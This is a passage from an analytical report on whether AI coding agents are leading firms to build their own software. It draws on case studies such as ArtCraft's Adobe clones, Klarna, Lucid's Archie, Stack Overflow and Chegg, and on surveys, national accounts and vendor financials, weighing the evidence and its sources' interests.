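| DesignCraft | Adobe InDesign | 123,000 | 69% | 47% |
| PhotoCraft | Adobe Photoshop | 443,000 | 59% | 45% |
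| EffectCraft | Adobe After Effects | 320,000 | 70% | 45% |
| SoundCraft | Avid Pro Tools | 73,000 | 54% | 40% |
| CADCraft | Autodesk AutoCAD | 146,000 | 57% | 38% |

The median rating was about 50 percent. The ratings are the developers' own estimates of progress, and nobody has checked them. PhotoCraft had the most code but one of the lower ratings, so the amount of code was a poor guide to progress.

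The project's developer also made a capability-based forecast. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that the developer promoted the Adobe replacements on Reddit and projected that they would match the originals almost completely within a month. The developer then told readers of the forum Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". The estimate in its roadmap was that full parity would take another 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agents' work.

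Ten agents working day and night would finish the work in 10 to 17 days. The month passed, but in late November ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* still labelled PhotoCraft and PdfCraft "early alpha", and VectorCraft, FilmCraft and LightCraft "in development". Either the remaining work was larger than the roadmap suggested, or the agents' time wasn't the main constraint.

The developers had meanwhile kept adding products. ArtCraft's *Crafting Apps* listed 13 in late October, and there were 17 a month later, including tools for animation and for painting 3D models. The developers seem to have found it easier to start another application than to finish the first ones.

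People who tried the programs found them useful but incomplete. In mid-October, the newsletter Popular AI (2026) concluded in *ArtCraft review* that the suite could not yet replace Adobe's for most professionals. VectorCraft could handle ordinary illustration jobs and PdfCraft everyday PDF tasks, but the testers ran into uneven performance, missing professional features, and trouble exchanging files with other programs. Some functions looked finished only in simple demonstrations.

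A later test, Brennan's *Testing LightCraft* (2026), was more favourable. Brennan, a fairly experienced Lightroom user, compared the two programs at the end of November. The editing controls were very similar, exporting was fast, and LightCraft also ran on Linux, which Brennan had wanted from Lightroom for years. The exported pictures ended up in an unexpected folder, a minor fault. An amateur photographer who needs only these functions might already be able to cancel a Lightroom subscription, even if a studio could not.

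So far, the suite's record doesn't support the explanation that customers stay for upkeep. Its programs fall short mainly because they are unfinished, and agents could finish them. Photo editing on a customer's own computer also needs less upkeep than payroll, because there is no server for the customer to run and no tax table to update, although somebody has to add support for new cameras and file formats.

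By 12 October, 876 people outside the project had proposed changes to the suite, and 2,075 had reported problems or asked for features. If they keep doing so, volunteers could maintain it for free, as they do Wikipedia. Brennan expects new features and fixes to continue because the code is open, but open code doesn't ensure that people will maintain a program, and many such projects lose their volunteers. Two months is too short to tell whether volunteers will stay or whether the developers will eventually charge for premium features, a possibility Brennan also raises.

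### Bruno, Postman and Notion

Installations give a better idea of whether people adopt the alternatives. Malo and colleagues used counts from Homebrew, a tool programmers use to install software on Macs. Their sample of 12 commercial products includes Postman, which helps programmers test the connections between programs, and Notion, a shared workspace for notes and projects. Bruno is an open-source alternative to Postman, and AppFlowy is an open-source alternative to Notion.

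| Product | Yearly Homebrew installs, 2019 | Yearly Homebrew installs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Postman | 63,350 | 139,258 |
| Bruno | Did not exist | 75,820 |
| Notion | 6,140 | 60,782 |
| AppFlowy | Did not exist | About 1,500 |

Bruno has reached 54 percent of Postman's installs on Homebrew, while AppFlowy has 2.4 percent of Notion's. The effort of switching may explain part of the difference. A programmer can try Bruno on their own, but a team that leaves Notion has to move its shared documents and persuade everyone to change. Homebrew also attracts programmers, who are Bruno's natural users but only a small part of Notion's.

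Bruno shows that a free alternative can win a large following against an established product. Bruno is weaker evidence about AI, because its developers started it before ChatGPT existed and the counts don't show whether agents helped them later. Postman's installs more than doubled over the same period, so Bruno may have attracted many people who would never have paid for Postman, or who use both. Installs also aren't paid seats, so Postman could gain installs while losing paying customers, or the reverse.

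GitHub and Homebrew data would miss the kind of replacement that the forecasts describe most often. If a payroll manager has an agent build a private tool, or asks an AI assistant to do the task, there may be no public project or installation to count. Demirer and colleagues' data also exclude internal business software. A private tool only has to suit the firm that made it, so customers could be replacing some paid products this way long before any public count showed it.

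## What buyers say and what they spend

Surveys can cover private tools that never appear on GitHub. The consulting firm McKinsey ran one between 4 May and 8 June 2026 and received 1,719 responses from 97 countries. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had turned down at least one software purchase, either a whole product or a single feature, because coding agents let it make its own version.

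McKinsey asked the question only of people whose organisations regularly use AI in some part of the business, who were nearly nine in ten respondents. If none of the other organisations declined anything for this reason, the share among all respondents falls to about 28 percent. McKinsey also weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP, which corrects for low response rates in large economies but doesn't make the respondents typical of firms in their own country. More than a third worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue.

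Declining a single add-on is enough to count as a yes, so a firm with 200 subscriptions that skipped one feature counts the same as a firm that has stopped buying software altogether. The survey didn't cover what the purchase would have cost, whether anybody finished the in-house version, or whether staff still use it. Only about two in ten respondents said their organisation was using coding agents at scale, so some of the decisions not to buy were probably based on a pilot project.

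McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and two of the survey's writers lead its AI consulting arm, so it has an interest in executives thinking they should do more.

### Differences between industries

| Industry | Declined at least one purchase | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 41% | 199 |
| Healthcare payers and providers | 39% | 47 |
| Professional services | 38% | 205 |
| Energy and materials | 38% | 153 |
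| Financial institutions | 36% | 148 |
| Media and telecoms | 34% | 71 |
| Pharmaceuticals and medical products | 33% | 55 |
| Travel and logistics | 31% | 56 |
| Consumer goods and retail | 29% | 116 |
| Engineering and construction | 28% | 72 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 27% | 95 |
| Insurance | 19% | 40 |
| Public and social sector | 17% | 71 |

Some of these groups are small. Even if the 47 healthcare respondents were a random sample, the true figure could be from about 25 to 53 percent.

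Insurance and the public sector rank lowest for building their own software, but healthcare and banking, which are also heavily regulated, rank above average. This suggests that legal responsibility isn't the main thing that keeps firms buying. It doesn't refute Klotz's advice to buy regulated systems, because a hospital may have built a staff rota and kept renting its patient records system, but it does suggest that regulated organisations find plenty of software they feel free to build.

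### What developers and executives report

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses, mostly from people who write software for a living. Of these respondents, 13,338 build software in-house and said what it was for, according to Malo and colleagues. Small scripts were the most common answer, at 77.3 percent, followed by internal tools for their team, at 63.0 percent. Only 18.6 percent, about 2,500 people, said they were replacing paid vendors.

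The respondents were volunteers, and more than a quarter of those who gave their employer's size worked alone or in a firm with fewer than 20 people. There is also no earlier figure to compare with the 18.6 percent. Some firms were replacing vendors with their own software long before coding agents existed, so it can't all be due to AI.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that developers who work with AI mainly use it to write code in areas they know (67 percent) and to debug (61 percent). Only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Debugging is maintenance, so agents already do part of the upkeep, but most developers still don't use them to run the software. In the same survey, 48 percent said they trust AI's output when they can easily check it, and under 7 percent trust it for many tasks including important decisions.

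Stack Overflow's question-and-answer site now gets few new questions. The company sells advertising, licences to its data, and a knowledge product for companies' AI systems. It gains from the spread of AI but has no obvious stake in whether firms cancel their payroll subscriptions.

Executives sound much keener on building their own software. EY (2026) commissioned a survey of 534 American business leaders, all senior vice presidents or above, in April and May. Among those whose organisations were investing in AI, 87 percent said they had fully deployed or were piloting programmes to build software in-house with AI, and 76 percent said off-the-shelf software no longer met their specific needs. But an organisation can pilot such a programme without replacing a vendor, and EY's published results don't show how many of these organisations had bought less software.

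The EY respondents also reported that problems with in-house software built with AI were slowing progress at 72 percent of the organisations. The leading barriers were shadow IT (34 percent), regulatory compliance (33 percent) and security (32 percent). Shadow IT is software that staff create or use without the IT department's knowledge. Vendors take on part of the compliance and security work, so these answers give the upkeep explanation some support, but they don't show that anyone returned to a vendor because of these problems.

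EY sells consulting on AI and risk, and in its announcement it recommends a "robust governance framework", which it can help clients design. Ninety-eight percent of its respondents reported a positive return on their AI projects, while only 37 percent of those in McKinsey's survey credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit. The questions differed, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about EY's percentages.

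Executives' predictions deserve even less weight. In EY's survey, 82 percent expected per-seat pricing to become less relevant in their industry within five years. A year earlier, 35 percent had expected to be spending at least $10 million on AI by now, but only 23 percent are. McKinsey found a similar gap in its poll, where 32 percent had expected AI to shrink their workforce over the year, but only 14 percent said it had.

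A survey by Retool, which sells tools for building internal software, comes closest to measuring replacement. In *The build vs. buy shift* (2026), 35 percent of teams said they had replaced "functionality of at least one SaaS tool". Retool's forum announcement, *Build vs buy* (2026), changed this to "replaced at least one SaaS tool", which is a much stronger claim because a team can rebuild one report and keep paying for the product it came from. The 817 people surveyed were Retool's "customers and builders", so most of them had already chosen to build.

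### The national accounts

If many firms were building instead of buying, the totals for purchased software should eventually suffer. The American national accounts divide private investment in software into three types. Malo and colleagues give the shares for packaged and in-house software, and custom software makes up the rest:

| Type of software | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packaged: the same product sold to many customers | 46.3% | 49.6% |
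| Custom: outside developers write it for one customer | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| In-house: the firm's own staff write it | 14.0% | 13.3% |

Packaged software gained share while custom and in-house software both lost it, with custom software losing far more. Perhaps agents let some firms manage without outside developers, but the shares alone can't establish that.

In-house software's share of software investment fell even though spending on it grew. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* shows that spending rising from $84.3 billion in 2022 to $97.4 billion in 2024. The bureau's *Private fixed investment* shows all software investment growing at the same pace, from $601 billion to $693 billion. On those figures the in-house share was still 14.0 percent in 2024, so the decline came either in 2025 or through later revisions to the data.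 The bureau's quarterly figures put total software investment 10 percent higher at the end of 2025 than a year before.

The in-house figure has a serious weakness as a measure of what agents build. It covers software "production by a business for its own use", according to the official definition quoted in Fleming (2024). Because this software isn't sold, it has no price, so government statisticians estimate its value from what it cost to make, mainly developers' pay.

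Suppose a firm employs five developers at $200,000 each, and they spend half their time writing programs for its own use. Leaving out other costs, the firm's recorded investment in that software is $500,000. If coding agents let the developers write three times as many programs, the recorded figure stays at $500,000. If the firm then dismisses two of them, the figure falls to $300,000, even though the firm is getting more new software than it did before the agents. And if a payroll clerk makes a useful tool in an afternoon, the accounts will probably not include it, because the clerk isn't a developer.

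Software purchases are easier to track in the national accounts than programs firms build for themselves. When a firm replaces a $50,000 package with its own program, it stops spending the $50,000, whatever value statisticians put on the replacement. A collapse in purchases would therefore be more likely to show up in the accounts than a boom in in-house development, and they show no collapse through 2025. But they can't show how much faster purchases would have grown without agents. They also capture SaaS spending imperfectly, because they measure investment and firms usually treat a monthly subscription as a running cost.

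### How both can be true

A firm that declines a new product keeps all its existing ones. Its spending stays the same or rises with prices and headcount, but without the increase the new purchase would have added. Neither the firm's accounts nor a vendor's list of cancellations would record the decision.

The sums are probably small as well. If 1,000 firms each spend $1 million a year on software and 320 of them decline a $10,000 product, total spending is $3.2 million, or 0.3 percent, lower than it would have been. That difference would be hard to detect in a market growing by 10 percent a year. To reduce the total by even 1 percent, those 320 firms would have to forgo about 3 percent of their software budgets on average.

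Timing also matters, because the national accounts series ends in 2025 and McKinsey asked its question in May and June 2026. Agents using the Claude Opus model released that July were much better at keeping a program working through twenty successive changes than those using the May model, so a firm that found building impractical in 2025 may have decided differently since. Firms on annual contracts also can't stop paying until the renewal date.

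Buyers may have declined some of the purchases for other reasons. Gartner's *Are We Entering the Final Phase of the AI Capex Rotation?* (2026) argues that technology chiefs spent two years moving money from older software to AI equipment, and that IBM's customers put off buying software to buy servers, storage and memory. An executive who cut a purchase to save money might still say in a survey that the firm could build the product itself.

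Organisations that build instead of buying still have to pay for AI models, and in EY's survey 82 percent of leaders said their organisation was concerned about these charges. Among McKinsey's respondents, the 6 percent who credited AI with the largest gains were the most likely to have declined a purchase, and nearly half had done so. They were also about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents.

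Malo and colleagues point out that the public data don't link any identified customer's home-made tool to a verified drop in that customer's purchases. To find out whether building tools reduces purchases, researchers would need several years of purchase records from firms that say they build their own.

### Gartner's $234 billion

In the best-known estimate of the spending at stake, Gartner (2026) forecast on 1 July that up to $234 billion, or roughly 20 percent of what organisations spend on business applications as SaaS, would be "exposed to agentic arbitrage" by 2030. Gartner uses the term to mean that agents complete tasks across several systems, so fewer people need to open each program and vendors sell fewer logins.

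That reasoning starts from what agents can do. Gartner's announcement cites no cancellations, renewals or survey of buyers. Gartner does expect buyers to put less emphasis on new tools and dashboards, but that is also a prediction. The $234 billion is therefore mostly a forecast based on agents' capabilities, and "up to" makes it an upper limit. The announcement also leaves unclear whether the sum is annual or a total for the whole period.

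Gartner does consider complementary assets, however. It advises vendors to keep their knowledge of each customer, and notes that agents that run a whole process typically need "heavy services engagement" today. It expects SaaS to change form and some of the money to go to new entrants and service providers.

Gartner also expects software spending to keep growing. Its forecast from the same month (Gartner, 2026) puts worldwide spending at $1,468 billion in 2026, up 15.5 percent, after growth of 13.9 percent in 2025. Channel Dive reports that Gartner expects growth of roughly 12 percent through 2030. If that is a yearly rate, spending would reach about $2,300 billion in 2030. Software companies as a group could then lose the full $234 billion a year and still take in far more than they do now, though the losses would still hurt the companies that bore them.

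Gartner sells research and advice to executives who buy technology and to the companies that supply it. An estimate that a large sum is at risk gives both groups a reason to want advice, whether or not the estimate is right.

### Accountants and their vendors

Accounting is a good place to look for early replacement of vendor software, because accountants know the work well enough to check a tool's output. Its rules also change every year, and mistakes are expensive. *Vibe Coding and Its Discontents* (Accounting Today, July 2026) described "a small but rising number of firms" that were making their own software with AI instead of going to a vendor. *Should accountants vibe-code their own software?* (Gaetano, 2026) names Claude, Replit and Cursor as the tools they use.

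In McKinsey's survey, 38 percent of professional services respondents said their organisation had declined a purchase. This does not necessarily contradict "small", because professional services is a much broader category than accounting, and McKinsey counts declining a single feature as declining a purchase.

Some firms get new tools from the staff who work with clients. According to *Crowdsourcing Code* (Gaetano, 2026), this also helps train those employees, and the firms treat the tools like any other project instead of throwing programs together. That care takes staff time, which should be counted in the cost of building the tools.

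Vendors seem calm about customers building their own software. *Vendors aren't losing sleep over vibe-coding — yet* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that home-made apps are changing how accounting firms deal with their suppliers but have had little effect on the market. In August, *Xerocon 2026* (Gaetano, 2026) reported that Diya Jolly of Xero, which sells accounting software, was not worried about competition from people who build their own. A vendor is unlikely to say otherwise at its own conference, but some accountants agree. On 30 November, *Your Accounting Firm is Not a Software Company* (Wagner, 2026) argued against building.

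Tax work will provide stronger evidence than any of these opinions. Firms that built their first tax tools in the summer of 2026 have not yet used them in the main American filing season, which begins in January, when they will have to apply new rules while clients wait.

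## Companies that switched and products that lost their customers

Accounting firms have not yet used their home-made tools for a full filing season, but a few companies have longer experience with similar decisions. The best known is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said on a conference call that Klarna was dropping Salesforce, which held its customer records, and Workday, its personnel system. According to ITPro's *How is he doing this?*, he linked the decision to Klarna's AI strategy and said the company had used AI to build its own, more flexible systems.

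Many people took this to mean that AI now did the work of both products. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, publicly asked where Klarna was keeping its employee, financial and customer information.

### What replaced Salesforce and Workday at Klarna

Klarna's answer that December was less dramatic than the reports. *Klarna Didn't Replace Salesforce & Workday with AI* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that Klarna had replaced Workday with Deel, another SaaS product. It had replaced Salesforce's customer records with a mixture of other vendors' products and its own tools, which it declined to name. Klarna kept Slack, the messaging service Salesforce owns.

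Siemiatkowski corrected the story in March 2025. "We did not replace SaaS with an LLM," he wrote, in a post that ITPro quoted. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) He added that storing customer records in an LLM would have its limitations. A language model produces likely text, so it is poorly suited to storing an account balance, which must be exact and may change from day to day.

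Klarna had instead brought its information together in a database from Neo4j. Neo4j's chief executive, Emil Eifrem, explained the change in Runtime's *Why Klarna chose graph DBs to shed SaaS*, though he sells the database and so has a reason to stress its importance. Klarna's data had been spread over thousands of SaaS applications. Klarna moved it into graph databases, which store items and the links between them, so a customer can be connected to a complaint and a contract. It then used language models to build an application that lets staff search the data by asking questions in ordinary language.

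| What Klarna used before | What it used afterwards | Who supplied the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Workday | Deel | Another SaaS vendor |
| Salesforce's customer records | Several tools that Klarna hasn't named | Partly other vendors, partly Klarna |
| Data scattered across many SaaS products | An internal application built on graph databases | Klarna, using Neo4j's database |
| Slack | Slack | Salesforce |

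The only direct replacement Klarna named for either product is therefore a competing subscription. Workday lost a customer to ordinary competition. Salesforce's loss fits the forecasts better because Klarna's own software took over some of the work, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

Klarna was also unusually well placed to do this. When Mitchell asked about Benioff's questions, a spokesperson said that Klarna was a licensed bank and so had good processes for handling personal data. A furniture retailer that wanted to copy Klarna would have to develop those processes or hire someone who had them. Siemiatkowski didn't expect many other firms to follow.

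### Klarna's customer service

Klarna made larger claims about the AI assistant that answers shoppers' questions. In a February 2024 announcement, reprinted by FF News as *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the company said the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, that repeat enquiries had dropped by 25 percent, and that customers got their problems solved in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

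Klarna's figure of 700 is an estimate of labour that depends on how many chats one person can handle. Divided among 700 people, 2.3 million conversations a month come to about 3,300 each, or more than 150 every working day. An agent who spent 11 minutes on each chat, one at a time, would finish about 44 in eight hours. The figure is plausible if agents handle several chats at once or if most of these chats were short and easy. If they were short and easy, though, the drop from 11 minutes to 2 partly reflects easier questions.

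The assistant also had a low standard to beat. March (2025) reports in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* that Siemiatkowski admitted Klarna had not been especially good at automated phone menus and FAQ pages. A decent help page would probably have satisfied some of the people in the 2.3 million conversations.

Wayt reports in *Klarna's AI Savings* that Klarna spent 14 percent less on customer service and operations in the first nine months of 2024 than in the same period a year earlier, while its revenue rose 23 percent. Relative to revenue, that spending fell by about 30 percent. But sales and marketing costs also fell by 16 percent, so Klarna was saving money in departments that had nothing to do with the assistant.

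In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, that the result was "lower quality", and that the company was recruiting people again. Ivanova (2025) treated this as a reversal in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, and people who think companies will regret using AI still often cite Klarna as an example.

The details don't support that reading very well. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna still had a few thousand outsourced human agents at the time. It was testing a scheme in which people could log in from home and take on work, much as Uber drivers do, and it hoped they would eventually replace the outsourced agents. The AI assistant's workload kept growing, from the equivalent of 700 agents to 800 by that May and 853 by November, when Klarna put the savings at about $60 million (CXM, 2025).

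By 2026 Klarna had settled on using both AI and people for customer service. Siemiatkowski said in February that AI would handle basic questions while people provided a "VIP" service, and that Klarna was recruiting some of them from its keenest customers. He said satisfaction scores were "through the roof", though CX Foundation (2026) quotes no numbers. His interviewer doubted that customer service staff usually get enough training for that kind of work. In July, *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* (Wilson, 2026) still described a mix of AI and human service.

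Klarna also reported that its headcount fell by 49 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. That figure is a poor measure of customer service staffing because outsourced agents work for other companies and aren't counted.

Klarna's experience only partly supports either side. AI took over a large and growing amount of work that human agents would otherwise have done, and kept doing it after the supposed retreat. But the company found that shoppers with complicated problems wanted a person who knew the product, and it decided to pay for one.

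### Archie, a tool that Lucid built for its sales staff

Ben Nelson, a product manager at the diagramming software company Lucid, wanted to help sales staff prepare for meetings by combining sales records, data on how customers use Lucid's products, and marketing material. He considered several commercial tools, including Gong and ZoomInfo, but judged that they did only 50 to 60 percent of what he needed. So he built Archie, short for Account Research Copilot, by describing it to an AI.

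Berger Cabral (2026), in *Build vs. buy in the age of AI*, interviewed Nelson after Archie had been in use for a few months. In a pilot with 30 people, Archie had run up hundreds of dollars a week in AI charges, before anyone tried to reduce them. If "hundreds" means $300 to $900, that is about $500 to $1,600 per person per year, which is in the range of an ordinary business subscription. At the same rate, the charges for 300 salespeople would be roughly $160,000 to $470,000 a year. Nelson had to spend time comparing cheaper models before a wider release.

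The code also grew in a way nobody had planned. Lucid's data team reviewed the first database queries, about 50 lines of code. As Nelson added features, the AI kept adding queries until there were nearly 5,000 lines. He said if people hadn't stepped in, there would have been "zero accuracy, zero confidence" in the results. A salesperson reading a tidy account summary would have had little chance of spotting an error in a query behind it, so the data team did the job a vendor's testers would otherwise do.

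Staff time probably cost far more than the AI charges. Berger Cabral says one product manager can build a prototype, but a proper internal deployment takes a team of at least eight people and two dedicated engineering teams. She doesn't say how long the work takes, but eight people at $200,000 a year each would cost $400,000 over three months, not counting the engineering teams.

Nelson called maintenance "the biggest unknown". He doesn't know what Archie will be like after a year and 50 additions, and he said Lucid was knowingly taking that risk. He still thinks building was right, because he expects the extra sales to outweigh the cost. He advises others to buy if a product meets 80 percent of their needs, to consider building if nothing meets 60 percent, and to assume they are underestimating maintenance.

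Berger Cabral works for airfocus, a Lucid company that sells software to product managers. Its readers might otherwise build their own software, so the warnings about upkeep serve the publisher's interests. But the interview also presents a decision to build as a success, which serves those interests less.

No vendor lost a subscription because of Archie, but the companies Nelson turned down lost a possible sale. A third of McKinsey's respondents reported the same kind of decision as Nelson's.

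### Stack Overflow's missing questions

Stack Overflow shows how fast people can abandon a product once AI does its job. Programmers who got stuck used to post a question on the site and wait for another programmer to answer. Malo and colleagues counted an average of 112,934 new questions a month in 2022 and 986 in September 2026, a fall of 99.1 percent.

The site was shrinking before ChatGPT arrived in November 2022. Monthly questions peaked at about 207,000 in March 2014 and fell by 36.7 percent between 2017 and 2022, probably in part because the common questions already had answers. But the earlier decline explains only a small part of the later one. Questions fell by about 8.7 percent a year over those five years, and at that pace the site would still have received around 78,000 a month in 2026.

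Malo and colleagues also cite del Rio-Chanona and others, who found that activity dropped more after ChatGPT's release than on comparable forums. This helps rule out causes that would have affected all the forums alike.

Stack Overflow's complementary assets, including a strong reputation, a community of experts and an enormous archive, looked hard to copy but gave the site little protection. The archive was public, so AI developers could train their models on it. Programmers can also paste faulty code into an AI assistant and get an answer about that exact code in seconds, with no risk that a moderator will close the question as a duplicate.

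These are counts of questions, however, which were always free to ask. The company makes its money in other ways, so its income need not have fallen anywhere near 99 percent.

### Chegg

Chegg charged students a monthly fee to look up step-by-step solutions to textbook problems or send questions to experts. It had 5.1 million subscribers in the first quarter of 2023, 4.7 million a year later, and 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2025. By that summer it had 2.6 million, 40 percent fewer than a year before. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut 45 percent of its staff.

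Chegg's market value fell from more than $14 billion in early 2021 to under $200 million four years later. It had lost about three-quarters of its peak value before ChatGPT came out. Much of that peak came from the pandemic, when students were studying at home, and the shares nearly halved in one day in November 2021, when students were returning to classrooms and enrolment was weak. The shares lost nearly half their value in a single day again in May 2023, after Chegg said that ChatGPT was affecting its growth, which is partly why people often blame ChatGPT for the whole collapse.

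Chegg lost only 8 percent of its subscribers in the first full year of ChatGPT, but 31 percent the following year, after Google had begun showing AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results. Many students used to find Chegg by typing a homework problem into Google. Chegg said that visits from non-subscribers were down 8 percent in the second quarter of 2024 and 49 percent in January 2025, and it sued Google the next month.

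Chegg wants damages, so it has an interest in blaming Google. But if Chegg is right, AI hurt it twice, by answering students' questions and by cutting off the route by which new students found the company. In Teece's terms, Chegg depended on a distribution channel that another company owned, and that company began to offer a substitute. A software vendor whose customers reach it mainly through ChatGPT would face the same risk.

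Chegg charged a monthly subscription, as SaaS companies do, but that didn't protect it either, because a student could cancel without moving any data or retraining anyone.

### Fiverr and Upwork

On the freelance marketplaces Fiverr and Upwork, businesses hire people for jobs such as writing, design, translation and programming. By October 2026, according to Malo and colleagues, the latest quarterly results compared with a year earlier as follows:

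| | Fiverr | Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| Active buyers or clients | Down 21.9% | Down 4.1% |
| Business on the marketplace | Revenue down 15.5% | Value of services sold down 3.6% |
| What the company reported about AI | Weaker demand and less traffic for the work most exposed to automation | More AI-related work |

Fiverr's revenue fell less sharply than its number of buyers, and spending per buyer rose, so the buyers who left were probably small ones, such as a café owner who once paid $40 for a logo and now gets one from an image generator. Fiverr built its business on small jobs at a fixed price. Upwork has more long projects and hourly contracts, where a freelancer may learn a client's systems and stay for months.

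That difference could explain why Upwork lost so much less, but so could differences in the two companies' prices, advertising or choice of customers. Two companies are too few to separate these causes. Malo and colleagues cite broader research by Demirci and others, who found that demand for easily automated freelance work weakened relative to demand for work that needs manual skills. But a job that disappears from a marketplace hasn't necessarily gone to AI, because the client may have given it to an employee or dropped it.

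### Answers and running systems

The cases mostly divide according to what people were buying:

| Product or service | What people got from it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | An answer to a programming problem | New questions almost stopped |
| Chegg | A solution to a homework problem | Subscribers fell 40% in a year |
| Fiverr | Often a small, finished piece of work | Buyers fell 21.9% in a year |
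| Upwork | Single jobs and longer working relationships | Clients fell 4.1% in a year |
| Workday at Klarna | A personnel system in daily use | Another vendor replaced it |
| Salesforce at Klarna | A customer-records system in daily use | Other vendors' products and Klarna's own tools replaced it |
| Sales research tools at Lucid | A system connected to company data | Lucid built its own instead of buying |

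A homework solution doesn't have to keep working after the student hands it in. In the cost formula from Malo and colleagues, a single answer has no hosting, maintenance or migration costs. The only costs are those of getting the answer, checking it and sometimes being wrong, and a programmer can often check an answer by running the code. A personnel system has to work again next month, with new staff and new rules, so hosting, maintenance and migration have to be counted too.

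The upkeep explanation predicts this pattern, but so do two others. The first is that running systems have had much less exposure to AI that could replace them. AI that answers questions has been widely available since late 2022, while Malo and colleagues date the start of the coding-agent era to February 2025. The second is that some products are easier to leave. Someone with a programming problem can choose where to take it each time, whereas a firm with a personnel system has to wait for its contract to end and then move its records. If either explanation is right, software vendors will lose customers too, only later.

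Klarna's decision to drop Salesforce doesn't fit the division well. A bank has to keep its customer records available, connected and secure, and it answers to regulators for them. If those needs reliably kept customers with a vendor, Klarna should have kept Salesforce or at least replaced it with a single product, as it did with Workday. Archie is a similar, smaller exception, because it draws on live data and needs constant attention. Both companies already employed engineers and decided they could do the upkeep themselves. That suggests upkeep is better understood as a cost that is lower for some customers than for others, rather than as a barrier that stops everyone.

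Klarna's customer service is an exception in the other direction. Shoppers use the answer to a payment question only once, so AI should have been able to take over nearly all of this work, but it took over much of it and left the complicated disputes. When a refund has gone missing, an explanation is of little use without someone who has the authority to find the money and correct the mistake. Customers can use a service only once and still need someone to be accountable for it. The products that collapsed furthest were used once and didn't need anyone to be accountable for them.

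Bruno, the free alternative to Postman, is a less clear case because Postman's installs have grown too. But Bruno's large following suggests that a program can be replaceable even if it needs years of maintenance, as long as volunteers maintain it for everyone.

### Which cases become public

These cases, like the famous forecasts, are a selective sample. Klarna was preparing to go public when it made its boldest claims, and Wayt described the company's enthusiasm for AI as part of a rebranding. Stack Overflow and Chegg are famous because their declines were extreme.

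Successes are also easier to announce than failures. Suppose that 100 firms replace a subscription with their own software and half give up within two years. If 20 of the successful firms publish an account and only 2 of the others do, then 91 percent of the published cases will be successes, although the true success rate is 50 percent. Ivanova reports an IBM survey in which only one in four AI projects had delivered the promised return, so many disappointments must never have become case studies.

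The accounts also tend to appear too early to cover upkeep. Nelson spoke after a few months with Archie. Klarna described its replacement for Salesforce within months of announcing it, and the people who maintain that system have not published what the work involves. A useful follow-up would give the yearly cost of upkeep, the number of serious faults, and how many of the original users still rely on the tool. The totals in Klarna's results, such as an 8 percent fall in operating expenses since late 2022, don't provide these figures because they combine the cost of its home-made systems with all its other spending.

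## What company accounts and share prices show

Klarna's accounts don't show what upkeep costs, but some vendors report how much customers pay them for it. Red Hat and Oracle are especially useful examples because Red Hat's customers could copy its code for free, and many of Oracle's customers had already bought their software.

### Red Hat's free code

Red Hat sells a version of the Linux operating system to businesses. In October 2018 IBM agreed to buy the company for $190 a share, or about $34 billion. In the year to February 2019, its last full year before the purchase, Red Hat had revenue of $3.4 billion, 88 percent of it from subscriptions, and an operating profit of $512 million (Red Hat, 2019).

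Nobody had to pay for the code of Red Hat's main product. The company acknowledged in its *Annual Report Fiscal 2019* (2019) that anyone could use, copy, change and redistribute it, as long as they didn't call it Red Hat. It listed free versions of Linux such as Debian and Ubuntu as competitors, including two that it sponsored, CentOS and Fedora.

A Red Hat subscription added technical support, security updates, fixes and upgrades, along with hardware and programs that other companies had certified to work with Red Hat's software. Red Hat would also defend customers, within limits, against claims that the software infringed someone's intellectual property. The company thought its trademarks might be its most valuable intellectual property. In Teece's terms, Red Hat charged mostly for complementary assets.

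This is strong evidence that companies will pay for upkeep and assurance when the code costs nothing. But Red Hat's contract terms also helped it sell subscriptions. As long as customers bought support from Red Hat, they had to buy a subscription for every copy of its software they ran, so a firm with 1,000 servers couldn't pay for 50 and apply the fixes to all of them. The accounts also leave out everyone who paid nothing, including firms that ran free Linux and did the upkeep themselves. There may have been many more such firms than subscribers.

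Coding agents could now do some of what Red Hat sold, such as finding and testing a fix, but they would have more trouble supplying a hardware maker's certification.

### Oracle's support contracts

Oracle's older business sells permanent licences for databases and other programs, which customers install themselves. Support is optional and includes patches, new versions and technical help. According to Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies* (2026), substantially all customers buy it and renew it every year.

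In the year to May 2026, Oracle took in $19.8 billion from software support and $4.7 billion from new licences (Oracle, 2026). Customers paid about four times as much for support as for new licences, even though they could have stopped paying for support and kept the programs they had.

Oracle used to publish the direct cost of this support. Oracle's *Q4 FY17 GAAP EPS UP 15% TO $0.76* (2017) puts it at $1.05 billion for the year to May 2017, when support brought in $19.2 billion. That figure excludes the research that produces patches and new versions. Subtracting all of Oracle's research spending that year, including work on hardware and cloud products, would still have left about $12 billion before selling and administrative costs.

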